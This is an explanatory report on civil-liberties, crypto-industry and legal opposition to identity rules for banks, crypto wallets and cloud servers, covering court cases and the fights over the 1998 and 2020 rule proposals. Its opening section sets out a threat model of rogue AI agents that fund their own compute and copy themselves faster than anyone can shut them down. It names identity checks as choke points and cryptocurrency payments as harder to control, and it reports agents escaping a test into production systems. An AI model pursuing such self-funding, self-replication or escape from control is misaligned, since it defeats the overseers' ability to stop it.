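# Civil-liberties opposition to identity requirements for computing and payments

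## Identity rules, the groups that oppose them, and why rogue AI raises the question

Identity requirements, usually called Know Your Customer (KYC) rules, are laws that make a business identify its customers before serving them. In the United States they began with banks, and since 2020 federal agencies have tried to extend them further into cryptocurrency and to rented computers. A loose coalition of civil-liberties groups, cryptocurrency advocates and trade associations has fought these attempts in written comments to the agencies, in court and in Congress.

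AI has given the dispute a new subject. A program outside anyone's control still needs a computer to run on, and unless it steals one it needs money to rent one. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, worked out what an AI agent (a system that plans and acts through software tools) would need to keep itself going without a human sponsor. Its expected revenue R has to cover its costs:

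E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(fees) + C(retries)

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and covering failed attempts. To survive efforts to shut it down, the agent must also start new copies faster than anyone removes the old ones.

Identity checks affect both conditions. A cloud provider that requires a passport before renting out a server slows the copying, and a currency exchange that requires one makes earnings harder to spend. Qu and colleagues treat the identity-gated account as a choke point, because closing it can stop the agent however much money it holds. They think payments are harder to control, because whoever has the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the funds without giving a name. In April 2026 they knew of no fully self-sustaining agent, and they expected central controls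 to make such agents rarer but not impossible.

Some evidence suggests that the checks matter. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites tests in which AI models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs but could not copy themselves from start to finish. Identity verification was a particular obstacle. Newer models may do better. KESQ's *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that agents had escaped a test and spent days in its production systems. By September, McConvey's *Agents are going rogue* (2026) was describing identity firms' efforts to build verification and human approval for agents.

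An identity check cannot apply only to the party it is meant for. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, raised this problem with a plan to identify foreign cloud customers. In its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats*, Daniel Castro observed that a provider can learn which customers are foreign only by making domestic ones prove that they are not. Similarly, a provider that wants to turn away programs with no person behind them has to ask every person for proof.

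### How an identity check works

The rule for US banks illustrates how identity rules work. Under eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, each bank must have a written, step-by-step procedure called a customer identification program.

Before a bank opens a checking account, it collects the customer's name, date of birth, street address and an identification number, which is a taxpayer number for Americans and may be a passport number for foreigners. Within a reasonable time, the bank verifies these details by checking an unexpired photo document or comparing them with a credit bureau's file or a public database. It needs only a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. If it cannot form that belief, its procedures should specify when to refuse, restrict or close the account. The bank also checks the customer against government lists of suspected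 terrorists, and it keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

Reporting is a separate duty that depends on the earlier steps. Jiang (2026), in *Crypto Money Laundering*, traces it to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks report currency transactions over $10,000 and file a suspicious activity report when a customer's conduct may indicate money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office in charge of anti-money-laundering rules. Congress strengthened the identity checks in the Patriot Act of 2001, after the September 11 attacks. A second Treasury office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), runs sanctions and publishes a list of people and entities Americans may not deal with.

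The case for these rules is that traffickers, fraudsters and extortionists need to spend what they take. Jiang argues that organized crime would collapse if they could not launder the money, and cites a United Nations estimate that criminals launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year.

### Wallets, ledgers, rented servers and proofs

KYC depends on an intermediary business to identify customers, and cryptocurrency does not always have one. With a hosted wallet, a company holds the keys that move the money. Like a bank, it can help a customer who forgets a password, identify the customer and freeze the funds. The DeFi Education Fund defines a self-hosted wallet as software on a person's own device that stores and manages the keys without an intermediary. US rules often call this an "unhosted" wallet. Covington's *FinCEN Issues Guidance to Synthesize Regulatory Framework for Virtual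 Currency* (2019) summarizes FinCEN guidance under which people who use such software for their own transactions are not money transmitters, so they do not have the identification duties of a money-transfer business.

Transactions from self-hosted wallets are still visible, because most cryptocurrencies run on a public blockchain, a shared record of every transaction that anyone can read. A Bitcoin address is a string of letters and digits that doesn't by itself identify its owner. But once somebody connects it to a name, they can trace every payment to and from that address, past and future, to that person. A name and home address on an exchange's form can therefore reveal far more than the same details on a bank's.

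Infrastructure as a service, or IaaS, is the rental of servers, storage or networks on which customers run software of their choice. Customers range from a small shop that rents a server for its website during the holiday season to a laboratory that rents thousands of AI chips for a month. Proposals to apply KYC to these rentals predate the recent incidents. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) urged the US government to adopt a KYC scheme for companies that sell AI computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity rules for cloud companies, which GZERO Media's *Banking rules are coming to AI* explains as a transfer from banking.

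Zero-knowledge proofs might soften the conflict. They are cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a customer at a bar could prove that she is over 21 without showing her name, address or birthday. A 2025 White House report listed such proofs among the ways to verify identity while protecting privacy, according to Biometric Update's *Digital identity integral to US crypto ambitions*.

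### The opponents and their interests

The general civil-liberties groups treat identity checks as one part of a wider fight over surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920, litigates over all kinds of constitutional rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), founded in 1990, does similar work on digital technology. Both rely heavily on individual donors. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) combines research with lawsuits, and Fight for the Future runs online campaigns that get large numbers of people to submit comments or call Congress. The Center for Democracy and Technology works more closely with legislators and companies. It has long taken money from foundations and from large technology firms, some of which rent out servers.

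Coin Center and the DeFi Education Fund have a narrower focus. Coin Center, a Washington research and advocacy group founded in 2014, defends the freedom to write and use cryptocurrency software, largely on constitutional grounds, and takes donations from the industry. The DeFi Education Fund began in 2021 with a grant from the token holders who govern Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as software on a blockchain. DeFi is short for decentralized finance, which means trading and lending without a company in the middle. Both groups have backers who stand to lose money if self-hosted wallets become hard to use, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

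Businesses that oppose identity rules have an obvious commercial interest. CoinDesk (2021) reported that the US Chamber of Commerce and the exchange Coinbase filed objections to the rule on self-hosted wallets that FinCEN proposed in December 2020. The venture capital firm a16z (2021), which invests in cryptocurrency companies, also objected, warning of harm to an industry the White House had called "critical and emerging". The Chamber of Digital Commerce, a trade association, told FinCEN that blockchains offer an "unprecedented ability to track and trace transactions", and named members that do the tracing, such as Chainalysis and Elliptic. A privacy group would find it hard to use that argument, because traceability is a large part of what it fears.

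Some opponents fit none of these descriptions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which submitted *Comments to Financial Crimes Enforcement Network on Regulation of Cryptocurrency Wallets*, is a pro-market think tank that opposes regulation in general and has long criticized parts of the Bank Secrecy Act. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2021), which also commented on the wallet rule, exists mainly to challenge the power of federal agencies.

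These differences are hard to see when all the groups oppose the same draft, but they would probably emerge in negotiations over a settlement. A cloud company might accept identity checks that cost little and also applied to its competitors, while the EFF would still object to the surveillance.

### Four objections and the replies to them

The legal paper *Private Again* (2026) describes the history of privacy technology as largely a negotiation over how much abuse regulators will tolerate in exchange for a given amount of legitimate protection. The same four objections come up in nearly every round.

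People may not speak, join a group or donate if they know that someone is recording their names. Payments reveal which clinic a person visits, which newspaper she reads and which cause she supports, and the groups argue that identification deters lawful choices. The EFF attacked the 2020 wallet proposal as a threat to both speech and financial privacy. The standard reply is that the proposal would have treated cryptocurrency like other money transfers. CoinDesk's *FinCEN’s Crypto Rules Aren’t as Unfair as Jack Dorsey Says* points out that FinCEN has required money transmitters such as Western Union to keep records of transfers above $3,000 since 1996, and the proposal would have applied the same threshold to cryptocurrency. That answers the charge of unfairness but does less to answer the privacy complaint, because a Western Union record exposes one transfer, while a named blockchain address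 can expose years of them. *Private Again* suggests a compromise for AI agents, in which their providers keep records that only a judge can order them to release.

Identity checks also create a risk of theft, because every business that performs them builds a store of documents that criminals want. ITIF warned that cloud customers would have to send scans of their papers and that hackers might target the providers to get them. The blogger Geudens made a similar argument in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* in November 2026, after a thief took data on some 1.2 million people in Flanders. The server in that case belonged to a contractor for municipal recycling centers, so it illustrates the danger of central storage rather than of KYC as such. Officials point to zero-knowledge proofs and to selective disclosure, in which a person shows one fact from a document and hides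 the rest. But the bank rule still requires banks to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number and keep them for years, so a proof that revealed none of these would not satisfy it.

A third group of people has trouble proving their identity, even though they have no reason to hide it. They may have no passport or driver's license, no fixed address, or papers that have expired. Regulators have addressed this problem fairly well, at least on paper. The bank rule in the eCFR requires banks to have procedures for customers who cannot present a photo document, and it lets someone without a street address give that of a relative or another contact. The identification number is harder to replace. A customer who has applied for a taxpayer number can open an account while waiting for it, but the rule makes no provision for someone to whom no government has issued a number.

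The last objection is that the checks fail to stop criminals. ITIF says criminals will use stolen payment details, shell companies or verified accounts bought from others. They can also use synthetic identities, which *Algorithms of Evasion* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, defines as mixtures of real and invented personal data. Jiang describes an online service, Only Fake, that sold AI-generated identity documents for getting past KYC. To show how little the system catches, she notes that financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, while roughly 13,000 cases at the tax service's criminal division or the FBI had some connection to one.

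Defenders can reply that a count of cases leaves out the criminals whom the checks discouraged, and that the rule requires only a reasonable belief about a customer's identity. Jiang's other numbers support both sides. Centralized exchanges, the businesses that KYC reaches most easily, handled about 60% of laundered cryptocurrency, so the checks apply where much of the money moves but fail to stop a great deal of it. It is unclear whether a rogue AI system would launder money as well as a professional. The replication tests are limited evidence, but they suggest that at least some models were worse.

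### From proposal to court

Most fights over these rules depend on procedure. A federal agency can make binding rules only where Congress has authorized it by statute. The agency usually begins by publishing a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, though it sometimes publishes a notice asking questions first. Anyone may then comment. The agency must consider the comments, answer the significant ones and explain its choices when it publishes the final rule. The bank identification rule followed this process. Congress ordered it in 2001, the U.S. Treasury and the banking regulators published a proposal on July 23, 2002, and they published the final version, with their replies to the comments, in 2003.

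Opponents of identity rules also object to short comment periods. FinCEN at first took comments on the wallet rule only from December 23, 2020 to January 4, 2021, which a16z counted as six business days. The EFF asked for at least sixty days, and more time after any changes. FinCEN reopened the period later in January, and it eventually ran to March 29, the date on the New Civil Liberties Alliance's comment. By comparison, FinCEN's recent plan to overhaul anti-money-laundering programs, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on April 10, 2026, and FinCEN (2026) took comments for sixty days, until June 9. Complaints about short periods are partly about fairness, but they also help prepare a lawsuit, since a court can strike down a rule if the agency gave the public no real chance to respond.

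Comments filed against a proposed rule also give opponents more time. Opponents can seldom sue over a proposal, because courts generally wait for a final decision, but they may not need to, since an agency can leave a proposal pending for years and a new administration can withdraw it.

Once a rule is final, someone it harms can challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The challenger may argue that the agency exceeded its authority under the statute, skipped a required step, or acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring a serious objection in the comments. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, which helps challengers. Challengers can also argue that the rule violates the Constitution, usually the First Amendment (speech and association) or the Fourth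 (unreasonable searches).

An agency may skip the comment stage for "good cause", which can include an emergency, or when the matter concerns foreign affairs, though a court may later reject its justification. Sanctions do not require public comment either. In 2022, OFAC listed Tornado Cash, a program that hides the link between the sender and recipient of cryptocurrency, without taking public comments. Congress can also impose identity checks directly, so the grounds for a court victory matter. If a judge finds that an agency lacked the authority for a rule, Congress can grant that authority by statute, but no ordinary statute can undo a ruling that the requirement itself is unconstitutional.

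## Anonymity and bank records before cryptocurrency, 1958 to 2001

By 2001, opponents of identity rules had won major Supreme Court cases on anonymous speech and private membership but lost both major cases on bank records. The Court held that freedom of association protected the privacy of a group's membership list, but it treated a customer's checks as the bank's own records.

### Anonymous members and anonymous leaflets

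*NAACP v. Alabama* began in 1956, when Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People from the state. His legal ground was that the NAACP, a New York corporation, had never registered to do business there, though he also complained about its support for the Montgomery bus boycott. A state court ordered the group to produce its records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP handed over nearly everything except the names of ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000 for contempt.

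In 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out Alabama's fine against the NAACP for withholding its membership list. Alabama had not disputed that members identified in the past had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and threats of violence. The justices concluded that disclosure was likely to make some members quit and to deter others from joining. Alabama objected that any reprisals would come from private citizens, but the justices replied that those citizens could act only after the state had forced out the names. Alabama wanted the list solely to find out whether the NAACP was doing business in the state without registering. The group had already admitted that it had been active there since 1918, so the names of ordinary members would have added almost nothing.

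The decision did not create a general right to anonymity. The NAACP had been willing to name its officers and employees, and the Court distinguished its ordinary members from paid solicitors, whom a state may want to identify to protect the people they deal with.

The main case on anonymous speech is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Ohio, some signed only "CONCERNED PARENTS AND TAX PAYERS". State law required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it, and the elections commission fined her $100. The Supreme Court overturned the fine by seven votes to two, after her death. According to the FEC, the federal campaign finance regulator, the majority described unsigned pamphlets as part of an honorable tradition of dissent and called anonymity "a shield from the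 tyranny of the majority".

The U.S. Supreme Court also found Ohio's law too broad because it covered true statements as well as false ones, individuals acting alone as well as organized campaigns, and leaflets that appeared months before a vote. The majority protected anonymity even though, as Scalia's dissent in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995) pointed out, every state except California had some law of this kind. The Court has never overridden legislatures in this way to protect the anonymity of a bank account.

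### The bank-record cases

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 gave the government more access to bank records. Congress worried that some large banks had stopped copying checks and that tax evaders were using accounts in countries with strict secrecy laws. Under the Treasury's early rules, banks had to copy many checks above $100, record the identity and taxpayer number of anyone with a financial interest in a new account, and report large cash transactions.

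Several bank customers, a bank, the California Bankers Association and the ACLU sued in June 1972. The ACLU made a version of the NAACP's argument, saying that copies of the checks passing through its bank account could identify its members and contributors. The lower court upheld the record-keeping but blocked the reports on domestic transactions, because the statute would have let the Treasury demand details of virtually all of them.

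In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both duties by six votes to three. It judged the reporting duty by the Treasury's actual rules, which were much narrower than the statute allowed. According to Murphy's (2001) report for Congress, *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules*, the Court also held that the burden on banks was not heavy enough to violate due process, that keeping the records was not an illegal search, and that the scheme did not invade freedom of association. The ACLU's claim failed largely because it came too early, before any official had used the records to look for its members.

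Justice Lewis Powell supplied one of the necessary votes but warned that a much broader reporting rule would at some point intrude on legitimate expectations of privacy. "Financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs," he wrote.

Two years later Powell wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976), the decision that has given opponents of KYC the most trouble. In January 1973, firefighters at a burning warehouse rented by Mitch Miller in Kathleen, Georgia, found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents took subpoenas to his two banks, which gave them copies of his checks and other records without telling him. Prosecutors used the checks at his trial as evidence of purchases for the still. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective, partly because a prosecutor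 rather than a court had issued them, and that the judge should have excluded the records.

The Court held, by seven votes to two, that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records because they belonged to the banks, so it did not decide whether the subpoenas were defective. The Court reasoned that he had voluntarily shown the information to the banks' employees, and that a depositor "takes the risk" that a bank will pass it on to the government. It applied this reasoning even though federal law required the banks to keep the records. Under this rule, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business.

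The weakest part of this reasoning is the claim that customers act voluntarily. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, quoted a California ruling that nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account, and that the records amount to "a virtual current biography". Justice Thurgood Marshall, who had worked on the NAACP's brief in 1958, objected that the Court had told customers in *Shultz* that their claims were premature and was now telling them that they were too late. The doctrine remains in force, although the Court made an exception for cell-phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

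Congress restored some privacy for bank records in 1978. EPIC's *Right to Financial Privacy Act* describes the law of that name as essentially a reaction to *Miller*. The law generally requires federal agencies to notify customers and give them a chance to object before a bank hands over their records. But as Murphy notes, it exempts information that banks must report under other federal rules. It therefore protects a person whose records an investigator has singled out, but does little about routine reports on everyone.

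### Source code as speech

In the 1990s the EFF backed a different First Amendment argument, that writing software is a form of speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code (the text that programmers write and read), a paper about it, and instructions for using it. The State Department classified Snuffle as a munition, so he needed a license to export it, and posting the code online could count as export.

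Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code was speech. The government then moved most encryption exports to the Commerce Department, under new rules. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, the district court struck down the new rules too, in 1997, as a prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking).

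In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one, on fairly narrow grounds. According to Internet Library, a site that summarizes internet cases, the panel found that the licensing system lacked procedural safeguards that the First Amendment requires, such as a time limit on appeals. The majority was also fragile. In a brief opinion reproduced in IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, Judge Myron Bright, who provided the second vote, accepted that code is communication between programmers. But he also accepted the dissenting judge's view that code controls computers, and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that role.

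On September 30, 1999, less than five months after the victory, the Ninth Circuit granted a rehearing before a larger group of judges in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) and withdrew the panel's opinion, so no court has to follow it. The government loosened its export rules before the rehearing took place, and the case ended in 2003 without another appeals ruling on the question. Bernstein largely got what he wanted, but advocates who cite his case as settled law overstate its legal force. They have firmer support in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

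Even the withdrawn opinion would be of limited use in challenging an identity check. Bernstein published under his own name, and he won a right to distribute a program without a license. That is quite different from a right to move money with a program, or to rent a server to run it, without identifying yourself.

### Whether the anonymity cases cover a payment or a server

To use *NAACP* or *McIntyre* against a KYC rule, opponents have to show that paying for something, or renting a computer, can be part of speaking or associating. They have a good case when the payment is a donation. A check to an unpopular group reveals the donor's sympathies about as well as a membership list does, and a leak can lead to the same reprisals. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court relied on *NAACP* to strike down California's demand that charities give the state the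 names of their major donors.

The best comparison for a server is a printing press. McIntyre made her leaflet on a home computer and paid a printer for extra copies. If Ohio had required every printer to record its customers' identities, an official with a subpoena could have traced almost any unsigned leaflet in the state. Someone who runs an anonymous website depends on a hosting company in the same way. *Miller* does not rule out this First Amendment argument because, as Powell noted in a footnote, Miller made no First Amendment claim. Powell added that the case did not involve a blanket reporting requirement.

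The government's first reply is that bank identity rules reveal a customer's name to fewer people. Ohio wanted McIntyre's name on the leaflet itself, where any hostile neighbor could read it. A bank customer gives her name to the bank, and officials usually need a subpoena or similar process to get it. A KYC rule also applies regardless of the customer's purpose, and most customers are paying for groceries or running a company's payroll system. The NAACP had uncontested evidence of reprisals, which most bank and cloud customers could not match. Alabama also had no real use for the names it demanded, while an investigator tracing a ransom payment needs to know who opened the account.

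The government has the better argument when a general identity rule is challenged. Challengers who rely on the anonymity cases are more likely to win exemptions for groups that can prove a danger of reprisals, or to defeat a rule that sends the government names in bulk without much reason. A challenge to identity checks on servers is somewhat more likely to succeed than a challenge to checks at banks, because hosting a website is closer to publishing and *Shultz* did not deal with it. But the Court made even that challenge harder when it upheld age checks for pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

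### The 1998 Know Your Customer proposal

Opponents of bank surveillance had much more success, for a time, with regulators. On December 7, 1998, the four federal agencies that supervised banks and savings institutions proposed nearly identical Know Your Customer rules. Banks already had to report suspicious transactions but had no explicit duty to search for them. The agencies also had in mind a recent scandal in which Citibank's services for wealthy clients had helped Raul Salinas, the brother of a former Mexican president, move large sums to Swiss banks.

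The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1998) set out the version of the proposal for the roughly 6,000 banks the agency supervised. Each bank would have needed a written program, approved by its board, by April 1, 2000. It would have had to establish who its customers were, where their money came from and what transactions were normal for them, then watch for unusual transactions and decide whether to report them.

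A bank could simply have recorded payroll as the source of funds for a worker whose account received only paychecks. A rich customer with deposits from many places would have required much more research. Banks could have sorted accounts into classes and checked only transactions that exceeded the limits for their class. They would have had to produce the supporting documents within 48 hours of an examiner's request.

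The FDIC considered making the programs voluntary but rejected the idea. It reasoned that if only some banks asked questions, customers could refuse to answer and switch banks, and criminals would gather at the banks that did not ask. It rejected an exemption for small banks for the same reason. The agency also expected objections about privacy, and asked the public whether the "actual or perceived invasion" of privacy was worth the benefits.

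The public strongly opposed the proposed rule. Critics included the consumer group Consumers Union and two conservative organizations, the Free Congress Foundation and the Eagle Forum, according to an ACLU (1999) press release. Gregory Nojeim, the ACLU's lawyer on the issue, told a House subcommittee that a fifth grader with a savings account would have to worry that a generous gift from her grandparents might bring federal agents to the door. *Privacy* (2003), an index of EFF's archive, lists comments EFF filed on March 5, 1999, objecting that the rule would make banks an extension of law enforcement. *Bank Rule Plan Raises Privacy Flag How To Be Heard* (Jordon, 1999) reports that Representative Ron Paul posted the proposal on his website and that the broadcaster Pat Robertson read out the FDIC's telephone number on television. Banks and their trade groups also objected, mainly to the cost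 and to the risk of losing customers to financial firms that the rule did not cover.

The FDIC received 254,394 comments, of which 105 were in favor, according to its withdrawal notice, *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). A spokesman told Jordon that the agency's previous record was under 3,500. The Federal Reserve (1999) counted more than 17,000 comments on its own version, and the OCC, which regulates national banks, reported more than 16,000 in *"Know Your Customer" Requirements* (1999).

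These totals are a better measure of organization than of public opinion. The Libertarian Party's *Know Your Customer regulation is wounded* (1999) credited 171,268 of the FDIC's comments to a website the party had opened on February 17, where visitors could e-mail a comment and alert their friends. In American Banker's *Privacy Advocates Make Hay From Failed Laundering Rule*, a party spokesman later raised the claim to about 180,000, or 71% of the total, and said the names would help the party recruit. An article the ACLU republished concluded that nobody was sure who had started the flood of comments. Still, the FDIC had invited comments by e-mail, and regulators could hardly dismiss a volume unlike any they had seen before.

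People also objected to some parts of the rule more than others. In *Proposed Regulation on "Know Your Customer"* (Sciacca 1999), an FDIC official told Congress that even banks without formal programs asked new customers for a driver's license or something similar. A lawyer for Nebraska's bankers told Jordon that the proposal had seemed reasonable until they saw the profiling and monitoring. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that Americans disliked having banks judge their transactions, but weaker evidence that they minded showing identification.

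The FDIC's chairwoman, Donna Tanoue, gave in on March 8, the day the comment period closed. "The public has spoken very loudly and clearly," she told the Associated Press in *FDIC Chief Yields On New Rules* (1999). On March 23 the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS announced the withdrawal in a joint statement, *Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rule* (1999). Many commenters had argued that the agencies lacked the authority for the rule, but the agencies did not concede the point. The FDIC cited the "overwhelming objections raised by the public". The OCC still thought banks should identify their customers and look for illegal conduct, and said most national banks already had policies for doing so.

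"The rule is dead," the FDIC's Christie Sciacca told American Banker, but some of its opponents knew they had secured little. Nojeim had warned that dropping the proposal without strengthening the privacy laws would be "a cruel hoax" on the people who had written in. The Libertarian Party feared that officials would bring the rule back once the outcry had died down. It reported that the Senate had voted 88 to 0 in support of telling the FDIC to drop the rule, but that Democrats had blocked a bill to make the instruction binding. It also reported that the House Banking Committee had defeated Ron Paul's attempt to ban similar rules from any agency. Congress was not firmly opposed to the idea, since the House had passed a bill in 1998 that would have ordered the Treasury to write Know Your Customer rules. The ACLU later campaigned unsuccessfully to repeal the Bank Secrecy Act.

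On August 31, 2001, Murphy reported that Congress had enacted no legislation on the issue. On October 26, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which ordered the Treasury to set minimum standards for verifying the identity of anyone who opened a bank account. The new requirement was narrower than the 1998 proposal, which would have made banks establish where every customer's money came from, but it settled the dispute over regulators' authority to demand identification. The 1999 campaign had stopped one rule without producing a court judgment or a privacy law, so it gave no protection against the new statute.

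## Reporting rules for cryptocurrency wallets, 2020 to 2026

The Patriot Act required banks to identify people who opened accounts, but a self-hosted wallet involves no account. In December 2020, FinCEN proposed identifying the owners of these wallets through the exchanges that transacted with them. The Treasury withdrew the proposal in 2024. Opponents of financial surveillance have had less success in court, where judges still treat an exchange's records much like a bank's. European lawmakers adopted stricter rules than the United States did, but they also left self-hosted wallets legal.

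### How the 2020 proposal would have worked

FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) would have covered banks and money services businesses, a category that includes most cryptocurrency exchanges. It would have applied when a customer sent cryptocurrency to, or received it from, a self-hosted wallet or a wallet at a financial firm in Burma, Iran or North Korea.

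Suppose an exchange's customer paid a freelance designer $4,000 in bitcoin, and the designer kept his wallet on his own laptop. Because the payment exceeded $3,000, the exchange would have had to verify the customer's identity and record the amount, the date, and the designer's name and physical address. It was supposed to do this before releasing the money. It would have kept the record in electronic form, searchable by the designer's name, in case investigators asked for it. The exchange would have held the designer's details even though he was not its customer, but it would not always have had to verify them.

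If the payment were $12,000, the exchange would also have had to report it to FinCEN within 15 days. The report would have contained both names and the transaction hash, a code that locates a payment on the blockchain. An official could have used the hash to find the designer's address and then seen every other payment to or from it, including those far below $10,000 and those made years before the rule existed.

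Splitting a payment would not have helped a customer much in avoiding a report, because the exchange would have had to add up the customer's transfers over 24 hours. FinCEN gave the example of three $6,000 transfers, at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on a Tuesday and 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The exchange would have reported the first two together, and the third only if more than $4,000 followed before 8 a.m. on Thursday. Splitting payments on purpose to avoid a report would have been illegal. Under the $3,000 rule, the exchange would not have had to add payments together.

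The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit over a similar tax rule described what an official might learn from one such report. In their example, summarized by Moore (2024) in *Carman, et al. v. Yellen, et al*, the government finds that a person donated to a mosque in 2016, paid for a son's sobriety treatment in 2018, gave to an unpopular political cause in 2020 and hired a marriage counselor in 2022. This is close to the worst case, because many wallets create a new address for each payment, so a single report might expose only part of a person's history. But analysts can often identify addresses with the same owner from the pattern of payments between them.

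### The government's case for the rule

FinCEN's main argument was that criminals used self-hosted wallets to hide transactions from regulated firms. Victims of ransomware (software that locks a computer's files until someone pays) often buy cryptocurrency at an exchange and send it to the attacker's own wallet. In 2017 and 2018, FinCEN had seen at least seventeen transactions above $10,000 between American financial institutions and self-hosted wallets tied to the Lazarus Group, which steals money for North Korea. The agency conceded that investigators could sometimes trace payments on the blockchain, but said tracing worked less well when the money passed through several self-hosted wallets or when the sender and recipient were unidentified.

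It is hard to say how much cryptocurrency activity was illicit. The estimates measure different things and vary enough for each side to choose the one it prefers. FinCEN cited an industry estimate that about 1% of cryptocurrency transactions by value in 2019 were illicit, or $10 billion. It thought the real figure might be higher, since it had received suspicious activity reports that year covering $119 billion, equivalent to 11.9% of the market. But most of that activity predated 2019, and a suspicious transaction is not necessarily a crime. Jiang cites an academic estimate of 23%.

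FinCEN estimated that the rule would require 1,284,349 hours of paperwork a year, which at $24 an hour is about $30.8 million, not counting new computer systems. It did not estimate how much crime the rule would stop, but argued that even a very small reduction in the chance of a major terrorist attack would justify the cost. It cited an estimate that the September 11 attacks did over $30.5 billion in direct damage to New York, so the rule would cover its cost if it cut the yearly chance of such an attack by about 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of that size isn't implausible, but FinCEN offered no evidence that the rule would achieve it. The calculation also omits lost privacy, and the same reasoning could justify almost any surveillance measure that cost $30 million.

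### What the opponents argued

The EFF called the proposal a "midnight regulation", meant to take effect before President Trump left office in January. It objected that people with self-hosted wallets would no longer be able to deal anonymously with anyone who used an exchange. Its formal comments cited protesters in Hong Kong, Belarus and Nigeria who had used cash or cryptocurrency to avoid surveillance. The EFF also doubted that the government could keep the data safe, since thousands of FinCEN files had leaked and hackers had just breached several federal agencies through SolarWinds software.

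The EFF also objected that the rule didn't suit wallets belonging to smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that pay out automatically when someone sends them a transaction. These programs have no name or physical address for an exchange to record, so a cautious exchange might have refused to send them money at all. A wallet controlled by an AI agent would raise the same problem unless the rule specified whose name to record.

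Coin Center took a more moderate position on one part of the rule. Its *Join us in responding to an unfair and discriminatory midnight rulemaking* accepted reports on transactions above $10,000, because banks already file them for cash, but objected to the demand for counterparties' names and addresses above $3,000. When a customer withdraws cash, the bank does not ask whom she will pay with it. The existing $3,000 rule for wire transfers does cover recipients, but a bank need only keep whatever recipient details come with the order. Coin Center argued that exchanges often could not obtain the new information, so the rule would secretly ban some innocent payments. It also predicted that more people would move their money into self-hosted wallets to avoid the trouble, leaving the police with less to examine.

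This last prediction is reasonable, and FinCEN had a similar worry, but it is not a decisive objection because people eventually have to exchange most of their cryptocurrency for dollars, and the rule would have applied when they did. The argument about equal treatment is stronger, but Coin Center didn't apply it consistently, since it warned in the same statement that the $10,000 reports would put its larger donors' names on a government list.

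The group was also preparing to sue. It asked supporters to donate to its self-hosted wallet, partly so it could show a court that the rule would harm it directly.

### Seven thousand comments and a quiet withdrawal

FinCEN defended its fifteen-day comment period by arguing that it did not have to take comments, because the rule involved foreign affairs and because a delay would let criminals empty their accounts at exchanges before the reports began. The Competitive Enterprise Institute replied that many of the transactions took place entirely within the United States. It added that the rule did not cover transfers between two self-hosted wallets, which were presumably more dangerous. Publishing the proposal had also weakened FinCEN's argument about delay, since it alerted criminals to move their money.

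According to CoinDesk, people had submitted well over 7,000 comments by January 7, 2021, although fewer than 4,000 were available to read. The 1998 bank proposal had drawn more than thirty times as many at the FDIC alone, but its opponents had three months to campaign rather than two weeks.

FinCEN twice extended the public comment period in January 2021, first under President Trump and then under President Biden (*Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets*, 2021). The agency never published a final rule, so Coin Center had nothing to challenge in court.

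One line in the Treasury Department's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2024) officially records that the proposal was withdrawn on April 12, 2024. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed until the agenda appeared in the Federal Register that August. CoinDesk's *R.I.P. Unhosted Wallet Rule* (2024) then reported the withdrawal as that week's news and said the proposal had arguably been dead for years.

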